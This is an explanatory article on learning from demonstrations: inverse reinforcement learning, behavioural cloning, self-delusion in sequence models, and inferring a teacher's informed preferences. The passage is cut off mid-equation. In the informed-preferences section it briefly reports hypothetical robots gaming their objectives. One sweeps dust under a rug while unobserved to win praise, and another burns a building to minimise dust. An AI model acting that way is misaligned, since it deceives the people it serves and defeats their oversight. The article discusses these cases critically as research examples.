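# Learning what a teacher wants versus learning how the world works, from demonstrations

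## What can a demonstration teach?

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning in which a system acquires an ability from a record of someone else's behaviour. The teacher is the person or agent who acts, whether or not they mean to teach. The learner is the system that observes and must later act itself. A demonstration is a record of a sequence of situations and the action the teacher took in each. Engineers use these records when they cannot specify in advance what a machine should achieve. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) gives the example of a system that ships to many people, each with their own preferences. Economists use similar records to infer what people value from the choices they make over time, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026)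 shows how close the mathematics of the two fields has become.

A demonstration mixes information about the environment with information about the teacher. The first concerns the environment's dynamics, meaning what happens when someone takes a given action. The second concerns the teacher's target, meaning what they are trying to bring about or think should be done.

A walk across a room is a small example of this mixture. A person comes through a door and walks to a desk on the far side. The floor is divided into squares, each one step wide. The straight route takes four steps and crosses a rug, which covers the three squares between the door and the desk. The person instead takes six steps: one to the left, four forward along the edge of the rug, and one to the right. A learner has a recording of this walk and will later have to move around the same room.

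### States, actions and rewards

The usual description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. A state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the square where the person stands. An action is something the person can do in that state, such as step in one of four directions. The dynamics give the probability of each next state for every state and action. A step to the left always ends one square to the left on a firm floor, but it may not on ice. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, writes the next state as a function of the present state and the control input, plus a random term for slippage, disturbances and errors in the model. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there.

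A reward function is the most common way to write down a target. It gives each pair of state and action a number for how good the teacher considers it. A discount factor between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

In symbols, the dynamics are p(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The reward function is r(s, a), the discount factor is γ and the policy is π(a | s). The value of a policy, starting from state s, is the discounted sum of rewards that it brings on average:

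V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Suppose the step that reaches the desk earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The four-step route is then worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the six-step route 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the floor were firm everywhere, someone who cared only about reaching the desk would walk straight across the rug. The detour therefore suggests that the person cares about something else or that the floor isn't firm everywhere.

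The best action in a state is the one with the highest value of

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states and V(s′) is the value of acting as well as possible from s′ onwards. The reward function and the dynamics both appear in this expression, so a change in either can change which action is best.

Someone who knows the rewards and the dynamics can calculate a policy. A recording of behavior contains states and actions but no rewards, so a learner has to infer the rewards from it. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) therefore starts from a Markov decision process without a reward function.

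The calculation above almost always picks out a single best action in each state, but in real data, different people in what looks like the same state do different things. Rawat and Rust explain that economists account for this by assuming each person knows something the observer does not, such as that their ankle is sore. The choice is then definite to the person but looks random to the observer, so the learner works with probabilities of actions.

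### Two kinds of factor

The probability of a whole recorded walk follows from these definitions. The person starts at the door. There is some probability that they step to the left, and then some probability that a step to the left from the door ends on the square to the left. From that square there is some probability that they step forward, and so on to the desk. Multiplying everything together gives

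P(walk) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

For a data set with many people i, each observed at many times t, Rawat and Rust write the same product as a likelihood, meaning the probability of the data as a function of unknown parameters θ:

L(θ) = ∏ᵢ ∏ₜ π_θ(aᵢ,ₜ | sᵢ,ₜ) p_θ(sᵢ,ₜ | sᵢ,ₜ₋₁, aᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Each π is the probability that the teacher takes a given action, and each p is the probability of a given transition in the environment. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of separate action and transition terms. An analyst can therefore estimate the transition probabilities first and then fit only the action terms, which Rawat and Rust call a partial likelihood.

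The probability of the walk around the rug is the product of six action probabilities and six transition probabilities. If the floor is firm, each transition probability is 1, so the probability of the walk is the product of the six action probabilities. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same simplification for environments in which every action has only one possible outcome.

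A learner can estimate the dynamics from the transition factors, and in a small problem it can do so by counting. The fraction of times that action a in state s led to s′ is an estimate of p(s′ | s, a). The teacher's motives have no bearing on this estimate, because the outcome of a step doesn't depend on who takes it or why. However, the motives affect which steps the recording contains. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, point out that experts demonstrate only desired behaviour in desired states, and that this is often too little for an accurate model of the dynamics. The person in the example never steps on the rug, so the six transition factors contain no information about whether it is slippery.

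The action factors are harder to interpret. A teacher who chooses well chooses by Q, which depends on both the reward and the dynamics. These are the dynamics the teacher believes in, since nobody can plan with probabilities they do not know. Herman and colleagues therefore use separate parameters for the reward, the agent's beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. In their likelihood, the action probabilities depend on the reward and the beliefs, while the transition probabilities depend only on the real dynamics. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) treats a state paired with an action as indirect evidence of the transition the person expected, whether or not it happened.

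The simulated task in Herman and colleagues' paper resembles the rug example on a larger scale. An agent crosses a landscape taken from satellite images. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 on open terrain and 0.3 in forest, so the agent has to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer paths in the open. Someone who saw only that the agent took the long path could not tell whether it disliked forest or expected its moves to fail there.

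An observer who knows either what people want or what they believe can infer the other from their actions. Economists commonly assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and attribute the behavior those beliefs don't explain to preferences. Rawat and Rust also cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes servers want to win the game and uses the direction of their serves to infer how likely they think each direction is to succeed.

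In the rug example, the learner knows neither what the person wants nor what they believe, and the same six recorded steps fit three explanations. The person may want to keep the rug clean, in which case their reward function gives squares with rug on them a lower score. They may think the rug is slippery, in which case the detour comes from their beliefs about the dynamics and an ordinary wish not to fall, and they need not care about the rug itself. Or they may walk that way from habit, perhaps because a table once stood where the rug is now, in which case neither a present preference nor a present belief about the rug explains the detour.

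### What the learner can take away

A learner may use such a recording to infer a model of the dynamics, the teacher's policy, or the teacher's target. Which of these it learns makes little difference until the task, the learner's body or the environment changes. The table assumes that the person wanted the rug kept clean.

| What the learner has | New task: fetch a book from a shelf | New body: a small drone | Changed environment: the rug lies elsewhere |
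|---|---|---|---|
| A model of the dynamics | Can plan a route once someone supplies the goal, but may plan it across the rug | Keeps the layout of the room; has to learn what its own actions do | Has to correct its map, and can then plan |
| The teacher's policy | Has no actions for the way to the shelf | Has probabilities for steps that it cannot take | Repeats the old detour, possibly across the rug |
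| The teacher's target | Keeps off the rug on the new errand too | Can work out a route of its own, perhaps straight over the rug in the air | Can plan a route around the rug's new position |

A model of the dynamics is useful for any goal, including goals the teacher never had. According to Rawat and Rust, most of the recent successes of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, depend on a model that can simulate outcomes. But such a model provides no basis for preferring one outcome to another, so someone has to supply that separately.

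The most direct use of a demonstration is to copy the policy, which is called behavioural cloning. It is supervised learning on pairs of situation and action, much like training a system to label photographs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other embodied systems, gives its objective as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. Behavioural cloning fits the action factors in the product above but does not identify the teacher's reasons for acting, so the clone would be the same whether the teacher acted out of cleanliness, caution or habit.

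That indifference is an advantage when the teacher's reasons are obscure and the learner will face the same conditions as the teacher. But the learner may fail in states that the teacher never visited. In an example from *Physical AI*, a robot that misaligns its grip slightly receives an observation unlike any in its training data, and its next action may be worse. A low error on the recorded data therefore does not guarantee success once the robot acts on its own. *Learning from Observation* (2025), another survey, warns that a cloned policy may "hallucinate" actions for states that the demonstrations barely cover. Engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van after training on human driving. Good drivers stay near the middle of the road, so their driving contained few examples of how to get back to it.

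Cloning can still work well. *Physical AI* reports that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks where the competing reinforcement-learning methods failed, and it attributes failures of imitation to training that covers too few situations and choices, rather than to supervised learning itself. It also relays advice to collect demonstrations under new conditions once repetitions under the old ones bring diminishing returns. But more recordings of people walking around a rug that stays in one place would still not show the clone what to do if somebody moves the rug.

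Inferring what the teacher wants is the more ambitious approach. The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward function from behaviour by assuming some relationship between rewards and actions. The learner can then use this reward function to calculate a policy for new dynamics. Lazzati and Metelli give moving from simulation to reality as the typical case. Demonstrations are easy to collect in the simulator, but the real world has different dynamics or tighter constraints, so the observed policy can fail if it is transferred unchanged.

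Changing the learner's body shows the difference between learning what a teacher wants and learning how the world works. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a four-legged "ant" lost the use of two legs after training. An imitation method that matches how often the expert visits each state and takes each action failed completely, because the signal it had learned from reflected the dynamics of the intact body. A related method, designed to separate the reward from the dynamics, allowed the disabled ant to learn to crawl. This shows that such transfer is possible, but the theory guarantees the separation only when an action always has the same outcome in a given state and the reward depends on the state alone, so we can be less confident in other settings.

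Examples from outside the laboratory support this. For Google Maps, researchers used 110 million trips to infer travellers' route preferences, including how they trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these preferences improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe this work is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning in a real-world setting. Economists face a corresponding problem when a government considers an unprecedented policy change. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour alone is little help in predicting the effects of a tax cut. A team of economists estimated what car owners prefer, then calculated how they would behave under other rates. Using this model, they predicted that a lower tax on new cars with a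 higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions.

The weak point of this approach is inferring the reward function from behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli stress that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well but can lead to different policies in a new environment. For the walk around the rug, one reward function penalises stepping on the rug, while another gives a bonus for the particular squares the person used. Both lead to the same path while the rug stays where it is, but if it is moved, only the first still penalises stepping on it.

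### Wanting something from the teacher

What a learner should extract from a demonstration depends on the learner's purpose. Cederborg distinguishes learners that try to find out what the teacher would like them to do from learners whose goal is to get something from the teacher, such as rewards or knowledge of how the world works. His survey is about the first kind.

Some learners imitate a teacher to get something for themselves. An animal may imitate a human because imitation earns it food, and a robot may watch people to enlarge the range of outcomes it can bring about. Such a learner can measure its own progress, so it should imitate whoever yields the most food or demonstrates the most useful things it cannot yet do. When the goal comes entirely from the teacher, the learner cannot observe it directly, and Cederborg regards this case as much harder to formalise. He treats every learning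 algorithm as resting on an interpretation of the teacher, whether stated or not. Even a system that simply copies actions relies on an assumption about how teachers' actions relate to what they want the learner to do.

His example is a teacher who eats candy in front of the television. The teacher may not want the learner to do the same, and may not like the tooth damage that predictably follows. A learner that models the teacher as pursuing a clear goal by the best available means, with a little random error, might conclude that the goal is tooth damage and find a more efficient way of causing it. The mistake lies in the assumption that links the teacher's behaviour to the teacher's wishes, so recognising more accurately when the teacher eats candy, or describing the damage more exactly, would not help.

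A learner meant only to find out what sugar does to teeth could learn that correctly from the same evening. Behavioural cloning would produce a system that eats candy. Cederborg suggests that a learner meant to do what the teacher would like should probably not imitate the teacher here, and should look for information elsewhere, such as in the teacher's reactions to the learner's own actions.

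## Why is learning what a teacher wants unlike learning how the world works?

A learner can assign probabilities both to what sugar does to teeth and to whether a teacher who eats candy wants the learner to eat it too. But the learner will find it much harder to discover a mistake about the teacher's wishes than a mistake about teeth.

### How a mistake comes to light

A household robot that has watched the walk around the rug can find out for itself whether the rug is slippery. Its model of the dynamics might give a probability of 0.95 that a step onto the rug ends on the intended square. When the robot takes the step, its next sensor reading shows whether it slid. If it slides in three attempts out of ten, 0.95 was probably too high, and the robot can lower it.

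The same steps don't reveal whether the owner minds. If the owner is out, the robot's camera and wheels give the same readings whether or not the rug is off limits. *A social learning formalism for learners* (Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2014) centers on this gap. Its learner has no sensor that measures its success and no formula for calculating it from other sensor readings.

An owner who is at home may frown, complain or press a button. If the robot predicts these reactions wrongly, it gets an error signal, but only about the owner's behaviour. It still has to guess how that behaviour relates to what the owner wants. Cederborg and Oudeyer consider a robot whose teacher has a plus button and a minus button. The teacher may be comparing the robot's latest action with the best possible action, with the best they have seen, or with the robot's last few attempts. A plus after the robot crosses the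 rug could mean that crossing is right, or only that the robot bumped into less furniture than before. The robot can test some of these interpretations by repeating the action, since a teacher who rewards good performance should press plus again, but one who rewards improvement should not.

No experiment can separate some of the other possibilities. An owner who minds but is too polite to show it behaves just like an owner who doesn't mind. Cederborg and Oudeyer describe pairs of hypotheses, one about what the teacher wants and one about how the teacher expresses it. Different pairs can predict identical feedback but recommend different actions. The learner can then only weight each recommendation by how plausible it found that pair beforehand.

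Parts of the physical world are hidden too, and engineers have a standard way to describe this, the partially observable Markov decision process. In its usual form, the learner does not see the full state but still receives the reward. Cederborg and Oudeyer point out that describing a learner with a teacher would require making the reward part of the hidden state, with an uncertain effect on everything the learner can see. Ambiguity is then a bigger problem. A robot whose goal is stated in terms of what it can observe can use either of two models of the dynamics if they match on every observation it could ever make. But two hypotheses about the owner's wishes can fit all the same observations and still imply different choices about whether to cross the rug.

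Philosophers describe a related contrast as a difference in "direction of fit". A belief should fit the world, so if the two disagree, the belief is wrong. But if the world doesn't match a person's desire, the person has a reason to change the world. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. The owner's wish for a clean rug is like the shopping list. The robot's model of the floor and its estimate of the owner's wish are both like the detective's record, because the model has to fit the facts about the floor and the estimate has to fit the facts about the owner. Footprints on the rug show only that the wish is unfulfilled,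 so they aren't evidence against the estimate.

### Failed and aimless behaviour

A person throws a basketball at a hoop and usually misses. Each throw shows where a ball goes when it leaves the hand at a certain speed and angle, so a learner interested in how balls fly can use the misses as readily as the hits. Watching a child throw balls around the gym without aiming would be just as useful, perhaps more so, because the throws would vary more.

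To learn what someone throwing a ball at a hoop wants, a learner has to assume something about what the thrower is trying to do. Otherwise, a long series of misses looks like the behaviour of someone who enjoys hitting the wall. Cederborg and Oudeyer use this case against an earlier formal definition of imitation, which measured success by how closely the learner's behaviour matched the demonstration. Under that definition, a robot that could put the ball through the hoop should instead miss exactly as its teacher did. They raise a similar objection to defining the learner's goal as approximating whatever function produced the demonstrations. Under this definition, a robot that can throw a ball much farther than its teacher would be making an error by doing so.

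A small calculation shows how much the assumption matters. Cederborg and Oudeyer mention the possibility of a teacher who demonstrates perfectly with probability 0.8 and otherwise acts at random. Suppose the person at the door is such a teacher and can step either forward onto the rug or left to go around it. If they want to keep the rug clean, they step left with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9. If they only want to reach the desk and the floor is firm, they step left with probability 0.2 × ½ = 0.1. A learner that considers the two wishes equally likely at first will give a probability of 0.9 to the wish for a clean rug after seeing the person step left.

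If the learner instead assumes that the person is wandering aimlessly, a step to the left has probability ½ whatever the person wants, so the learner's estimate stays at 0.5. The recording is the same in both cases, and the learner can learn the same things from it about where a step to the left leads.

Learners may be able to improve their assumptions with experience. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest that a robot could first learn an easy task from a large number of demonstrations, some of them failures. Once it knows the task, it can identify the failures and look for a facial expression that accompanies them. It can then use that expression to discount failed demonstrations of a harder task. Even imperfect detection of failures will help if it improves on treating all demonstrations alike. This is a proposal rather than an experimental result, and it depends on the teacher making a similar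 expression when either task goes wrong.

Skilled demonstrations, by contrast, are clearer evidence of the target, but they cover too few states to teach the dynamics well, as Herman and colleagues pointed out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) discusses DAgger, a method that addresses the effect of this narrow coverage on imitation. The learner acts for itself, and an expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches, so an expert has to be available. But a robot can fill a gap in its knowledge of the dynamics on its own, by driving over the rug.

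### When the learner starts to act

Once the robot moves around the house, its records contain its own steps as well as its owner's. Whose steps they are doesn't affect what the robot can learn about the dynamics, but it matters a great deal for learning what the owner wants. The owner's choice to walk around the rug is evidence of what the owner knows and wants, but when the robot walks around it, only the owner's reaction could be such evidence.

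Sequence models can fail to make this distinction. A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item in a series from all the items before it. Engineers can use one for behavioural cloning by training it on records of experts at work and having it carry out the actions it predicts. But each action it carries out becomes part of the series, and the model then treats that action as something an expert did. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting errors "delusions".

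The simplest example has two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Let θ stand for the box with the prize, a for the box someone opens and o for what they find. The model learns from records that include a and o but not θ.

When the model sees the expert open box 1, it correctly predicts that the expert will find the prize there. But when the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about θ, so it picks at random. If it picks box 1, it calculates that P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, because in all its records people opened box 1 only when the prize was there. The same happens with box 2, so the model always predicts that it will find the prize, but half the time it finds the frog.

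The solution Ortega and colleagues give is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a). An intervention has effects like any other action but provides no information about the reasons an expert would have had for it. The two ways of updating on an action and its result differ by a single factor:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

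The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that an expert would take this action if θ were true. It belongs in the calculation only when an expert, rather than the model, chose the action. The last factor remains in both cases, so the model can still learn from what its actions lead to. With this correction, a model that has picked a box at random assigns a probability of ½ to the prize being in that box until it looks inside.

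In the box example, θ is a fact about the world that the expert knows, but it can also be something the teacher wants. Suppose a model has learned from two equally common kinds of household. In one kind, the rug is off limits, and people walk around it nine times out of ten. In the other, nobody minds, and people cross it nine times out of ten. A robot controlled by this model arrives in a new house while the owner is out, and happens to cross the rug twice. The owner comes home, sees it cross a third time and frowns. Suppose the owner would frown with probability 0.7 if the rug is off limits and 0.1 if it isn't. The table gives the model's probability that the rug is free to cross.

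| Stage | Robot's crossings treated as a teacher's choices | Robot's crossings treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one crossing, owner out | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After two crossings, owner out | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| After a third crossing and a frown | 0.99 | 0.13 |

In the middle column, the robot becomes almost certain, before anyone has reacted, that it is allowed to cross the rug. The first crossing also raises the probability of a second from 0.5 to 0.82, so the error reinforces itself. The owner's later frown has almost no effect.

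Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar problem with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. They modeled an expert who chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They then ran the model six times for twenty rounds each, without specifying which machine was best. In three runs, the model treated its own past choices as the expert's, and it settled on an inferior machine in two of them. In one of those two, it played the same machine in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times. In the other three runs, it treated its past choices as interventions, tried several machines, and was mostly playing the best one by the end. Three runs of each kind are too few to show how often a model would get stuck, but they illustrate an error that the equations predict.

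In a conversation with a language model, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos, and the assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. Its first answer is still in the text it predicts from, and it treats that answer as if someone who knew the menu had written it. They expect the error to be small when other observations provide a lot of information about the hidden factor, which here is what's on the menu, as a copy of the menu would. They also warn that if a model's output is included in later training data, the model will relearn its own mistakes.

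A model can learn to treat its actions correctly if an expert takes part in the training. The model chooses an action, and the expert, who knows θ, reveals what they would have done. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, but the sequence continues from the action the model actually took. Ortega and colleagues call this "counterfactual teaching". It resembles DAgger, but it addresses the bias from a hidden factor, which remains however much data the learner has, whereas DAgger matters less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert.

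Recordings alone can't provide this kind of training. If the expert in a recording opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording might start with box 2, but the prize may have been in a different place that day. A larger collection has the same problem, because the hidden factor influenced every choice in it. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem in general, and argued that the learner would need some hypotheses about the hidden factor. For a robot that learns from its owner, these would include hypotheses about what the owner wants.

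### When has the learner succeeded?

A model of the dynamics is easy to score. An engineer sets aside some recorded steps, computes the probability the model assigned to each outcome, and averages the logarithms. Cederborg and Oudeyer look for a comparable measure for a learner that is trying to do what its teacher wants. They start with an artificial situation where such a measure exists and remove the simplifications step by step.

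At the start, the teacher has a utility function u*, which gives a number to every combination of world state and learner's action and takes all future consequences into account. The teacher and the learner can both see the whole world, and the learner knows how the teacher's signals depend on u*. The learner's score is the value that its policy π achieves on average in a randomly chosen state s:

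score = E[ u*(s, π(s)) ]

The learner doesn't know u*, but it can calculate how probable each candidate is given the teacher's signals and then choose the policy with the highest expected score.

In the next version, the learner also has to work out how the signals depend on u*. It can improve both estimates together, since knowing more about what the teacher wants helps it interpret the signals, and vice versa. Cederborg and Oudeyer then let the learner choose actions for the information they provide. They next remove the teacher's complete view of the world, and then the learner's. This adds uncertainty about whether the teacher wants the apartment to be free of dust or wants to believe that it is. They also remove the learner's knowledge of how common the different kinds of teacher are. An exact calculation soon becomes impractical, but u* still exists, so the learner still has a right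 answer to approximate.

The seventh and last step removes u*, because real people don't have a function in their heads that assigns a number to everything a robot might do. This makes no difference to the learner, which never had access to the values of u*. But an outside observer now has no number, even in principle, to measure how well the learner has done.

Cederborg and Oudeyer replace it with the teacher's informed preferences. They define these for a particular choice that the learner faces, by imagining a version of the teacher who knows and understands everything the real teacher would consider relevant on becoming aware of it. This includes facts, unfamiliar concepts and strategies the real teacher hasn't thought of. The learner succeeds to the extent that it does what the informed version would consider best for the real, uninformed teacher.

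One of their examples is a cleaning robot that sweeps dust under a rug. The teacher sees a clean floor and is pleased. A teacher who wants the apartment to be clean would object if they knew about the dust, but one who only wants it to look clean before guests arrive might not. A robot that maximises praise should sweep the dust under the rug while the teacher isn't looking. A robot that tries to follow the teacher's informed preferences should wait until the teacher is watching, because the reaction will help it learn which the teacher wants. The teacher's informed preferences can therefore guide a robot's behaviour even though nobody can calculate them.

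The definition is based on what is best for the uninformed teacher because an informed version of the same teacher may need different things. Cederborg and Oudeyer illustrate this with Steve, who buys an expensive security robot because he expects a man called Bill to break into his building and wants a video that will get Bill convicted. A masked man who is clearly taller than Bill breaks in. The robot hides, raises the alarm and sends pictures, and Steve orders it to come forward and film Bill's face. An informed Steve would know that the burglar isn't Bill and would steal the robot if he saw it, so he might well want it to stay hidden. But suppose Steve will never find out that the burglar wasn't Bill unless the robot comes forward. The real Steve may care more about finding this out than about the robot, whereas the informed Steve already knows it.

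Cederborg and Oudeyer argue that every robot in an unstructured environment faces unknowns, whatever its goal. Crushing a butterfly, for example, could unforeseeably affect whether Steve has a car accident the next day. This is their reply to the objection that no robot could work out what Steve would think if he were fully informed. He might even give up on revenge if he understood his own motives better. They add that a simpler criterion only hides the difficulty. A robot built to minimise dust could get a perfect score by burning down the building, and someone would still have to recognise that the criterion was a bad one.

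This is a good answer to worries about unpredictable consequences, but it is less convincing if the informed teacher has no settled opinion. If Steve's wishes would depend on the order in which he learned the facts, it is unclear which wishes the robot should follow. Cederborg and Oudeyer call the question of what Steve would want empirical in principle, but nobody can carry out the experiment. They accept that the learner can at best be optimal given its assumptions and information, and that its assumptions may be wrong.

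### Judging facts and judging norms

A teacher could try to avoid these difficulties by stating a rule in factual terms. If the rule is "no shoes on the rug", it seems a learner only has to recognise shoes and rugs. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's judgments about rules can be broken down into factual judgments like these.

The researchers invented a dress code, a policy for school meals, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited anything that had at least one of three features. For example, a dog broke the code if it was large, was poorly groomed or looked aggressive. They collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

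One group answered factual questions, such as whether a dog was large, without seeing the rule. The researchers applied the rule and counted a violation if a participant had reported any of the three features. Another group read the rule, judged whether the dog violated it, and then indicated which features justified their judgment. Twenty people in each group labelled every item, which gave 40,000 judgments per group for each rule.

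The two methods should be equivalent, but the factual questions led to more findings of violations under all four rules. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the individual comments and 37.8% of the meals. They differed significantly on 63% of the meals that people answering the factual questions disagreed about. People judging a violation were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. Whether people consider a dog large seems to depend partly on whether being large would break the rule.

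To test whether the difference arose because people who read the rule knew more about the situation, the researchers asked a third group the factual questions with added context, for example that the dogs should not be out of place in small indoor spaces. Their answers still differed from the judgments about violations. In further checks on part of the data, it made no significant difference whether people gave their judgment before or after answering about the features, or whether they were asked about violating the rule or complying with it. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone.

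The difference also appeared in image and text classifiers trained on each set of labels and tested on new items, with people's direct judgments about violations as the correct answers. Classifiers trained on the factual labels were less accurate and more likely to report a violation where people saw none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data.

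A system meant to judge violations as people do has to match their direct judgments, although someone who thinks those judgments were too lenient could read the same results as a measure of that leniency. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers selected items in which at least one of the features was arguably present, and a random sample would probably contain fewer close calls. The experiment also covers only part of what a learner of targets has to infer, since the participants applied someone else's rule and didn't say what they wanted themselves.

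Large language models learn from far more varied material than a set of feature labels. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that the models' judgments about whether a rule was violated depend on the rule's purpose as well as its wording, and reliably track human judgments. These results held when the researchers varied the instructions and the rating scale.

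Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, tested whether language models distinguish predictions from recommendations, a distinction they trace to David Hume's separation of what is from what ought to be. They gave six models 697 scenarios, each about two people with identical qualifications but different demographic backgrounds. They asked each model who was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, who should. A model's score is positive if it treats the two people equally more often when recommending than when predicting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged +0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged +0.52. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.14, or about zero when the prompt didn't tell it to pick one person. In a simplified version of the prompt, removing a single word could change a model's average by as much as 0.46.

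## How is a target inferred from demonstrations?

A learner can infer the teacher's target, which is not in the recording, by testing candidate reward functions. For each candidate, it uses the dynamics to calculate how a teacher with that reward function would probably act, then compares the result with what the teacher did. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* outlines, most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms repeat these two steps, adjusting the reward function until the calculated behaviour resembles the recorded behaviour. The algorithms differ in how they define resemblance and how they choose among the many reward functions that achieve it.

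### Two candidate targets for one walk

Suppose every step across the room carries a penalty of 1, and the learner considers two targets. Under target A, the person cares only about speed. Under target B, crossing the rug carries an extra penalty of 5. For simplicity, the person chooses once, at the door, between the straight route of four steps and the detour of six, and there is no discounting.

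The learner also needs a teacher model, meaning an assumption about how a target leads to behaviour. A common choice is a noisily rational teacher, who chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. A coefficient in front of the value sets how reliably the teacher picks the better option. With a coefficient of 1, the probabilities of the detour are

P(detour | A) = e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.12

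P(detour | B) = e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁹ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.95

If the learner considers A and B equally likely at first, one detour raises the probability of B to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or about 0.89. A second detour on another day raises it to 0.98.

The dynamics affect the inference by changing the values of the routes. The straight route is worth −4 under target A only if the floor is firm. Suppose instead that each attempt to step onto a square of the rug has a one-half chance of leaving the person in place. Crossing the rug's three squares then takes six attempts on average, so the straight route is worth −7 under A and −12 under B. Someone who cares only about speed would now take the detour with probability 0.73, so seeing the detour once raises the probability of B from 0.5 to just 0.58.

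This calculation is a small case of Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007. Their method starts with a prior probability for every reward function in a large space. There are too many to list, so it samples them with a random walk that visits each one in proportion to its probability given the recording. The spread of the sample shows how uncertain the learner should be, but only among the explanations the learner started with. Neither A nor B describes someone who walks around the rug from habit, so the 0.89 doesn't account for that possibility.

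### Margins and feature counts

The first IRL algorithms did not use probabilities. Ng and Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, looked for a reward function under which the teacher's policy is at least as good as every alternative. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, so they also required the teacher's policy to be better than the alternatives by some margin. In the rug example, the detour is worth −6 and the straight route is worth −4 minus the penalty for crossing the rug. If the margin is 1, any penalty of 3 or more meets the requirement.

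The learner needs the dynamics here to calculate the value of the alternative policies, and it needs a way to choose among the reward functions that pass the test. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell's choice matches the most probable answer in Bayesian IRL under a prior that favours rewards of zero in most places. In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues refined the idea by requiring the teacher's policy to beat other policies by a larger margin the more they differ from it.

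Margins work badly if the teacher is inconsistent. Suppose the person usually walks around the rug but crosses it once when they are late. The detour would have to score higher than the straight route on most days and lower on that one, and no fixed penalty for crossing the rug allows both. Ziebart and colleagues made this objection in 2010, arguing that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that teachers care about things missing from the learner's description of the situation.

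Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that a learner can do as well as its teacher without finding the right reward function. They described each state and action by a list of features φ(s, a) and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). For the walk, the features could be the number of steps and the number of rug crossings. The value of a policy is then

V^π = w · μ(π), with μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀, a₀) + γ φ(s₁, a₁) + γ² φ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

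where μ(π) is the policy's expected feature counts. If the learner's counts equal the teacher's, its policy is worth exactly as much as the teacher's, whatever the weights w are. The recorded walk has six steps and no crossings. A robot that went around the other side of the rug in six steps would match these counts, although its first step would be to the right instead of the left.

The feature counts a policy produces depend on the dynamics, so matching them in one room does not guarantee a match in another. The learner also cannot identify a single target, because many different weights fit the same counts.

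### Maximum causal entropy

Many policies can also produce the same counts. Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random of them, on the principle that a learner shouldn't assume any regularity that the data don't require. They measured randomness by causal entropy, which includes randomness in the teacher's choices but not in the environment. Their earlier method (2008) measured the entropy of whole trajectories. Rawat and Rust explain that this biases the learner towards risky actions when the dynamics are uncertain, because it counts random outcomes as well as random choices.

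In symbols, the learner solves

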